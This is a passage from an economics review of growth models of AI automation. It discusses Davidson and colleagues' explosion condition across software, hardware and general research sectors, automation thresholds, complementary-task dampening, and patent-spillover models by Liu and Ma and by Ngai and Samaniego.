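This is the formula behind the table above, except that here no tasks are automated at the start. With f = 10% and σ = 0.5, output rises a hundredfold. Even spread over a decade, that is growth of 58% a year. Erdil and Besiroglu argue that only a σ below about one third would prevent gains this large, and they consider values that low somewhat implausible.

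If only software improves, however, f is about 0.98, and the result is just the one-time 4% gain from free software described in the previous section. To produce 30% annual growth for ten years with σ = 0.5, AI would have to automate 73% of all tasks in that time. Faster computing research could lead to automation on that scale, but AI would then be doing most of the work in hospitals, factories and power plants too. The argument is convincing for AI that can replace people almost everywhere, but it gives little reason to expect very fast growth from better software alone.

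Erdil and Besiroglu also estimate that energy use could rise about a thousandfold before it matched the sunlight reaching Earth, and that built-up land could expand nearly a hundredfold. A hundredfold rise in output at 30% a year takes less than 18 years, so these physical limits would allow a long period of very fast growth. But the calculation doesn't show how quickly the economy could expand toward those limits. They think it could double its capital fast enough, and cite China's sustained growth of about 10% a year as a precedent. If computing advanced rapidly while energy and construction technology did not, builders would have to triple China's pace with roughly today's methods.

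They find slow automation of physical work one of the more convincing objections. A 10,000-fold rise in output spread evenly over 80 years amounts to only 12% growth a year. But they think the full transition is unlikely to take more than 30–40 years, and when tasks are complements, automating the last ones brings the largest gains. Growth could therefore stay moderate for decades while robots lag, then rise sharply.

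### Simulating the direction of research

Neither GATE nor the model in *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) has separate research sectors for biology, energy or manufacturing. *Bridging Distant Ideas* pools all research into one sector and examines whether AI would lead firms to attempt bigger or smaller advances. In the model, firms innovate by combining existing ideas. Combining ideas from distant fields fails more often but produces a larger advance when it works.

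AI raises the chance of success for every combination, most of all for distant ones. It also helps competitors, so each new product earns profits for a shorter time before a better one replaces it. Under some conditions, automating a few research tasks leads firms to attempt more distant combinations, while automating many leads them to return to small, safe improvements. Knowledge may still grow faster because innovations arrive more often, but in some simulations its growth eventually slows.

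A count of new discoveries could overstate how much AI speeds up a field. Bazzichi and colleagues cite a study of the natural sciences in which researchers who used AI published about three times as many papers, while the range of topics narrowed by nearly 5%. Evidence from biology is more encouraging. After the release of AlphaFold2, basic research increased on proteins whose structures had been unknown, relative to those with known structures.

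## Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek: linked research sectors

In *GATE*, research improves only chips and AI software, and productivity in the rest of the economy stays constant. Davidson and colleagues (National Bureau of Economic Research working paper 35155, May 2026) add research in other fields. Their model has three research sectors: software, computer hardware, and a general sector that covers all other fields, including biology, energy and manufacturing. The economy makes a single final good, which people can consume or invest.

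*Is Automating AI Research Enough for a Growth Explosion?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2025) began with a claim by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, which is quoted at the start of the project's slides. Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that automating AI research would be enough for a growth explosion, because millions of automated researchers could then remove the remaining obstacles to automating everything else. In the finished model, automating software research alone has no effect on economic growth, but adding a little automation in other sectors makes growth explosive within a few years.

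### Two feedback loops

The model treats AI as a kind of labour whose quantity can grow without limit:

AI labour = software quality × computing power

new computing power = chip quality × spending on chips

In each sector, AI does a fraction f of the tasks and people do the rest:

effective labour = (human labour)^(1−f) × (AI labour)^f

This form sets σ between tasks at one, so more AI labour can always make up for a shortage of people. Effective labour then produces output together with capital:

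output = A × (effective labour)^0.6 × (capital)^0.4

Here A is TFP. General research raises A, software research raises software quality, and hardware research raises chip quality. Each type of research follows an idea production function like the one in the first section, with effective labour as the research effort.

Chip design is an example of the technological loop. If AI takes over part of the work of laying out and testing circuits, engineers can try more designs each year, and chips improve faster. Better chips run more AI, which helps design the next generation of chips and also helps with software and other research.

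In the economic loop, the extra AI labour also makes goods and improves methods in other industries, which raises output. Some of the added output goes to buying more chips, which supply more AI labour. This loop would exist even if chips and software never improved.

Ordinary economies have a weak version of the economic loop, through spending on laboratory equipment. In the 2025 slides, Davidson and colleagues give equipment an exponent of 0.1 in research and set β, which measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, at 3.4. With those values, the loop has about a twentieth of the strength needed for explosive growth. Automation strengthens the loop by letting people buy more of the labour as well as the equipment.

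### The explosion condition

The table shows how a 1% rise in AI labour affects each sector. Here fS, fH, fA and fY are the automation shares in software research, hardware research, general research and production, and rS, rH and rA are the returns to research in the first three.

| Sector | Eventual effect of 1% more AI labour | With the paper's values |
|---|---|---|
| Software research | Software improves by fS × rS % | fS |
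| Hardware research | Chips improve by fH × rH % | 5fH |
| General research | Output rises by fA × rA ÷ 0.6 % | 0.53fA |
| Production | Output rises by fY % | fY |

The third row divides by 0.6 because higher TFP also leads to more investment. General research raises TFP by fA × rA %, which raises output, and some of the extra output becomes new machines that raise output again. With a capital exponent of 0.4, the final gain in output is 1 ÷ 0.6 times the initial gain. The same multiplier applies to production, where it cancels the labour exponent of 0.6.

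Software quality, chip quality and spending on chips multiply together to give AI labour, so their percentage gains add up. Spending on chips rises in line with output. Growth is explosive if the original 1% leads to more than another 1%:

fS × rS + fH × rH + fA × rA ÷ 0.6 + fY > 1

If the sum is 0.8, an initial 1% gain leads to another 0.8%, then 0.64%, and the total gain approaches 5%. If the sum is 1.2, every round is larger than the last. The sum plays the same role as Jones and Tonetti's index of increasing returns, but it has a separate term for each kind of research.

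Davidson and colleagues take r from Bloom and colleagues for general research (0.32) and chips (5), and use a round value of 1 for software. The condition becomes

fS + 5fH + 0.53fA + fY > 1

Spending on chips, population size and starting growth rates affect how soon an explosion happens, but not whether it happens.

The general version of the model allows any number of research sectors, with direct links between any two of them. A matrix records how strongly each technology or stock of capital responds to every other one. The system explodes if the largest eigenvalue of this matrix, which measures the combined strength of all the feedback loops, is above one. The three-sector condition is a special case where research sectors affect one another only through AI labour and output.

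### How much automation the condition requires

The first four thresholds in the table are from Davidson and colleagues, and the other three follow from the same condition.

| Where AI automates tasks | Share of tasks at the threshold |
|---|---|
| Everywhere equally | 13% |
| Software and hardware research | 17% |
| Hardware research only | 20% |
| Software research only | 100% |
| Everywhere except hardware research | 39% |
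| General research and production | 65% |
| General research only | Never reached |

Even fully automating general research brings the sum to only 0.53, which fits Trammell and Korinek's view. Hardware research is the exception because its returns are so high.

In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column for general readers, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues write that automating a task in hardware research has about ten times the effect of automating one in production. The condition implies five times the effect. Ten is close to the ratio between the effects in hardware research and general research.

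Growth can also rise a great deal below the threshold. If AI does the same fraction f of tasks everywhere, the long-run growth of output is multiplied by

(1 − f) ÷ (1 − 7.53f)

where 7.53 is the sum of the four coefficients. Growth is 1.5 times as fast with 5% automation, twice as fast with 7%, 3.6 times with 10% and 9 times with 12%. The column puts the doubling at 8%. Most of the increase therefore comes just before the threshold, and a small error in the automation share can separate a modest acceleration from an extreme one.

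The thresholds also depend on the returns to research, which economists know only roughly, so the next table applies the condition to other estimates. Its last column shows the sum in the paper's main simulation, where AI does all software research and 5% of tasks elsewhere.

| Assumption | Threshold for equal automation | Sum in the main simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Paper's values | 13% | 1.33 |
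| Software r = 0.45 (low estimate for frontier AI) | 14% | 0.78 |
| Software r = 2.5 (high estimate for frontier AI) | 11% | 2.83 |
| Hardware r = 2.5 (TFP of the chip industry) | 20% | 1.20 |
| Hardware r = 0 (chips cannot improve further) | 39% | 1.08 |
| General r = 0 (other research has no effect on TFP) | 14% | 1.30 |

The 13% threshold depends mostly on chips, and it triples if they reach a physical limit. *GATE* includes that possibility, but this model does not. In the main simulation, software matters most. With 5% automation elsewhere, growth explodes only if software's returns exceed 0.67, and the low estimate for frontier AI is below that.

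Forethought's earlier *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* explains the loops without equations. It put the chance that software alone could sustain accelerating progress at about 50%, and gave 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production. The 50% figure fits an estimate of r close to one, but a coefficient of 5 would suggest much more confidence about chip technology than 65%.

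The last row of the table is the most relevant to uneven progress. In this model, slow progress in biology, energy and manufacturing barely weakens the feedback. Even if research in those fields contributed nothing to growth, the sum would fall only from 1.33 to 1.30.

### The simulation

Davidson and colleagues simulate what happens after AI suddenly takes over some fraction of the tasks in each sector.

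| Tasks AI does in software research | Tasks AI does elsewhere | Sum in the condition | Time until the singularity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 1.00 | No singularity |
| 80% | 5% | 1.13 | 16 years |
| 100% | 5% | 1.33 | 6 years |

In the first case, software improves faster and faster, but output grows exactly as it would have without AI. This is because people use AI only to write better AI, and not in factories, hospitals, chip design or drug research.

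Software progress accelerates in this case because chips keep improving in the ordinary way. With r = 1, each software improvement adds just enough AI labour to offset the greater difficulty of finding the next one. Software would therefore improve at a steady rate with fixed computing power, and any increase in computing power speeds it up. Because the sum is exactly one, software never becomes infinite in finite time.

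In the 5% cases, AI also does 5% of the work in hardware research, all other research and goods production. These small shares have large effects because the quantity of AI labour is growing quickly. They add 0.33 to the sum, of which 0.25 comes from hardware research, 0.05 from goods production and less than 0.03 from all other research.

Automating the last fifth of software research brings the singularity forward by ten years. In the example based on Benjamin Jones's formula, the same step added only one percentage point to output after a decade. The results differ because better software in this model increases the supply of a kind of labour that every sector uses.

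Davidson and colleagues also simulate equal automation in every sector. The sum is 1.13 when AI does 15% of tasks and 1.51 when it does 20%, so the singularity comes sooner with 20%. (The paper's text gives the two dates the wrong way round, but the note to the figure has them right.)

The date of a singularity is a poor guide to growth in the years before it. In the simplest one-equation model of explosive growth, the growth rate is inversely proportional to the time left. With a singularity 16 years away, the growth rate would double in eight years and double again in the next four. According to the column, an economy just above the threshold could also take many decades to explode.

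### Why the simulated explosion comes so soon

The simulation starts from recent trends in AI, with software improving at a continuous rate of 110% a year, which makes it about three times as efficient each year. This matches an estimate in the column that the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability has fallen by about two thirds a year since 2012.

This starting rate is very fast. With r = 1, software can keep improving 110% a year only if research effort also grows 110% a year. AI companies have recently managed something like this by hiring quickly and buying huge numbers of chips, but they could not keep it up for long without automation. The simulation in effect assumes that AI takes over research at the height of an investment boom.

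If every growth rate in the model, including population growth, started at half its value, each stage would take about twice as long, and the six years would become about twelve. The condition would still hold because it does not depend on starting speeds.

The simulation also uses investment rates that Davidson and colleagues call unrealistic. Higher investment turns output into chips and machines sooner, so the economic loop runs faster. They include a slower run in an appendix. The six-year result is best read as an example of how fast the model can run, not as a forecast.

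Another problem is that the model leaves out the time it takes to build chip factories and the cost of expanding quickly, both of which the 2025 slides list as omissions. TSMC's first Arizona factory took about four years. At that pace, a six-year explosion would allow time for only one round of new factories, although better designs and software could still improve the output of existing factories and chips.

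The model's predictions for the first year are also hard to believe. Under the production equation, AI that does 5% of tasks and improves 110% a year through software alone adds 0.6 × 0.05 × 110% = 3.3 percentage points to annual output growth, and more chips would add to this. By comparison, the OECD's highest estimate for AI's contribution to US TFP growth is 0.9 points, with far more than 5% of tasks exposed to AI.

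The gap comes mainly from setting σ to one, which means the automated 5% of tasks have the same influence on output no matter how much AI labour there is. But a clinic with perfect transcription software would still be short of doctors, rooms or scanners.

### Adding complementary tasks

Davidson and colleagues therefore also study tasks that are complements. The important quantity is then the percentage by which effective labour rises when AI labour rises by 1%. If σ = 1, this percentage always equals the automation share, but if σ is below one, it falls as AI becomes abundant.

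Suppose AI does half of the tasks and σ = 0.5. The response is 0.5 when there is as much AI labour as human labour, but only about 0.01 when there is 100 times as much. Doubling AI labour from there would raise effective labour by about half a percent, because the tasks that people still do cause nearly all the delays.

This weakens the loops just as they start to speed up, an effect the column calls "endogenous dampening". If σ = 0.5 between tasks in every sector of the main simulation, the response in software research stays at one because that sector has no human tasks left. In the other sectors, the response starts at 5% but falls to 0.5% once there is ten times as much AI labour. The sum in the condition falls from 1.33 to 1.03.

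The result is much worse in the version with 80% of software research automated, where a tenfold rise in AI labour cuts the response in software research from 80% to 29% and the sum from 1.13 to 0.32. Growth would then stop accelerating unless AI kept taking over more tasks. Software growth of 110% a year would by itself produce that tenfold rise in about two years.

More automation can prevent the dampening, provided it comes quickly enough. If people and AI each divide their work evenly among their tasks, as in Aghion and colleagues' model, the response stays constant when

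growth of f ÷ (1 − f) = (1 − σ) × growth of AI labour per person

The table applies this to a sector that starts with 5% of its tasks automated, with σ = 0.5.

| AI labour per person, relative to the start | Response if AI still does 5% of tasks | Automation share that keeps the response at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 0.5% | 14% |
| 100 | 0.05% | 34% |
| 1,000 | 0.005% | 62% |
| 10,000 | 0.0005% | 84% |

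If AI labour grew only as fast as software does at the start, each row would take about two years. Automation outside software, which is 5% in the main simulation, would then have to reach about a third of all tasks within roughly four years and more than 60% within about six, including tasks in drug trials, construction and power generation. So although the explosion started with software, broad automation would have to sustain it.

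Once AI does nearly all tasks, it would have to take over about 42% of the remaining human tasks each year to keep up with AI labour growing 110% a year. That is about 25 times the past rate that Jones and Tonetti estimate. An explosion would require even faster automation, because AI labour's growth would keep speeding up and automation would have to reach 100% by the date of the singularity.

The automation path is an assumption in the model. Whether AI could follow that path depends on how quickly better AI learns new kinds of work, which the model does not cover. The 2025 slides list this as an open question.

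If people must always do some tasks, the response eventually falls towards zero and the explosion ends, but growth before then could still be very large. With σ = 0.5 and 1% of tasks reserved for people, effective labour can rise 10,000-fold. In general research, with r = 0.32, this would eventually raise TFP about 19-fold. If 10% of tasks were reserved for people, TFP would rise only 4.4-fold.

The slides give two reasons why such bottlenecks might be less serious than a low σ suggests. First, software that runs twice as efficiently lets researchers do twice as many experiments on the same chips, so better software partly relieves the shortage of computing power that slows software research. This applies to AI research much more than to biology. Second, a 2024 study by Aum and Shin found that software and labour are substitutes rather than complements.

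In their slides, Davidson and colleagues also ask why automating agriculture did not cause explosive growth. Tractors led to more food, more food supported more people, and more people could invent better tractors. They suggest that diminishing returns were stronger in farming than in computing, and that bottlenecks also played a part. They add that farm automation may have been one step on a longer path to explosive growth. The example still shows that a real feedback loop can run for a century without making growth accelerate indefinitely.

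### The effect of a single final good

Complementary tasks create a bottleneck in the model, but it has only one final good. As in *GATE*, spending therefore cannot shift between industries, so the model leaves out a second kind of bottleneck, the Baumol effect between products.

This affects the production term in the condition. If 5% of the work in every industry is automated and σ = 1, a millionfold rise in AI labour doubles output through production alone, and further rises keep adding to it. If the automated work instead made up all of one industry with 5% of spending, as in the two-sector example with σ = 0.5, the gain could never exceed about 11%.

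Pooling also hides differences within general research. The model treats a 5% automation share the same way whether AI does 5% of the work in every field or most of the work in mathematics and none in clinical trials.

An appendix to the slides shows how one might separate the fields. It divides TFP into two technologies, each with its own returns to research and a fixed weight in the total. In that version, a field's contribution to the explosion condition would be

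weight × returns to research × automation share ÷ 0.6

Suppose biology research had a weight of 18%, the same as health care's share of GDP, and returns of 0.2, similar to those for corn yields. Automating all biology research would add 0.06 to the sum, as much as automating 1.2% of the tasks in chip research. This comparison covers only which sectors can set off an explosion and leaves out what people would gain from better medicine.

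Even this version combines the technologies with σ = 1, which keeps the weights fixed and so leaves out the Baumol effect. No run in the paper combines that effect with the research loops. Estimating how long an explosion in computing could continue while medicine, energy and construction lagged would require a model that includes both.

### Direct links between fields

In the calibrated model, software helps other research only by supplying AI labour. The model omits spillovers between fields, such as a chemist borrowing an idea from computer science or a discovery in physics making a new kind of chip possible. These spillovers are central to two earlier groups of models.

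Liu and Ma (2021), in *Innovation Networks and R&D Allocation*, measured the links with more than 36 million patents from over 40 patent offices. They sorted the patents into 131 technology classes and recorded how often patents in each class cited patents in every other class. In their model, new innovation in field i is

scientists in field i × ηᵢ × q₁^(ωᵢ₁) × q₂^(ωᵢ₂) × …

Here q₁, q₂ and so on are the stocks of knowledge in each field, ηᵢ is a constant, and ωᵢⱼ measures how much field i relies on field j. Each field's ω values add up to one. If every field's knowledge doubled, each scientist would produce twice as many innovations, which is just enough to keep percentage growth the same, so growth can continue forever but cannot explode.

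This difference from the model of Davidson and colleagues comes from an assumption, not from the patent data. Citations show where a field gets its ideas, but not whether the total effect of earlier knowledge is more or less than one. Liu and Ma's model also has no AI labour that people can buy with higher output.

Their model does give a clear answer about speeding up a single field. In the long run, knowledge in every field grows at the same rate, and making research in field j k times as productive raises that common rate by

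λ × aⱼ × ln k

where λ measures how quickly research adds to knowledge, and aⱼ is the field's "innovation centrality", its importance as a direct or indirect source of ideas for all the others. The centralities add up to one.

If software had a centrality of 0.1, making software research ten times as fast would eventually have the same effect on growth as making all research 1.26 times as fast (the tenth root of ten). Another tenfold speedup in software would be equivalent to speeding up all research by a further factor of 1.26. The slow fields would gain permanently, unlike in the two-sector example, but their gain would be modest compared with the speedup in software.

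Software would grow faster than other fields only temporarily. As it advanced, its researchers would run short of new ideas from the slower fields, and its growth would fall back to the common rate. This is hard to reconcile with the history of computing, which has improved much faster than other technologies for about eighty years. The economy may still be far from the model's long run, or computing may rely on other fields less than the model requires.

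The patent data suggest that innovation in one field spills over into others. Changes in research taxes affected some fields more than others, and Liu and Ma used these differences to separate spillovers from shocks that hit related fields at the same time. A field's innovation rose after innovation in the fields it cites, but not after innovation in the fields that cite it. Spillovers were also much stronger through these citation links than through purchases between industries.

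Computing, semiconductors and medical science are among the most central fields. Faster progress in the first two should therefore help many others, but if AI left medical research behind, the loss would extend beyond medicine. Liu and Ma also calculate that the United States could gain the equivalent of about 8% more consumption every year by moving researchers between fields, with semiconductors among those that should get more.

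Ngai and Samaniego (2008), in *Research and Productivity Growth Across Industries*, used US patent citations and found large spillovers between firms in the same industry but relatively weak ones between industries. This differs from Liu and Ma's conclusion, but the two results may be compatible. Weak spillovers can still be measurable, and Liu and Ma use narrower technology classes, so some spillovers between their classes would fall within a single broader industry.

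In Ngai and Samaniego's model, industries can grow at different rates forever. An industry improves faster if its new knowledge builds more effectively on its existing knowledge. Allowing growth rates to differ fits computing better than assuming a common rate. The model combines consumer goods with σ = 1, as Liu and Ma's does, so spending shares stay fixed in both.

Their model also contains an economic loop, because research uses capital and technical progress makes capital cheaper. Long-run growth of technology in the industries that make capital goods is population growth multiplied by

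1 ÷ [(1 − ρ)/ψ − α/(1 − α)]

where ρ measures how much new knowledge benefits from old knowledge, ψ measures the returns to current research inputs, and α is capital's share of costs in both production and research. (The formula uses continuous growth rates.) Steady growth requires the bracket to be above zero.

When ρ and ψ are both 0.5 and α is one third, technology grows twice as fast as the population. If α rises to 0.4, it grows three times as fast. If α reaches 0.5, the bracket falls to zero and steady growth is no longer possible. Automation that replaces researchers and workers with machines raises α, so a model built to explain ordinary differences between industries has much the same threshold as the AI model.

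In a later version, *Accounting for research and productivity growth across industries*, Ngai and Samaniego (2009) asked which features of research best explain why some industries improve faster than others. Differences in how much capital research uses could not explain the gaps. Differences in how much new knowledge builds on old could explain them, but implied the wrong pattern of research spending. That left diminishing returns to research activity as the most likely main factor.

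This finding supports Davidson and colleagues' decision to give chips, software and general research very different returns. It is less clear whether their omission of direct spillovers matters much. The weak links that Ngai and Samaniego found suggest that it is minor, while Liu and Ma's evidence suggests that faster computing research would help other fields even if AI did none of the research in those fields. Both sets of patents mostly predate current AI, and neither can show how much a biologist gains from an AI system that can draw on the whole literature.
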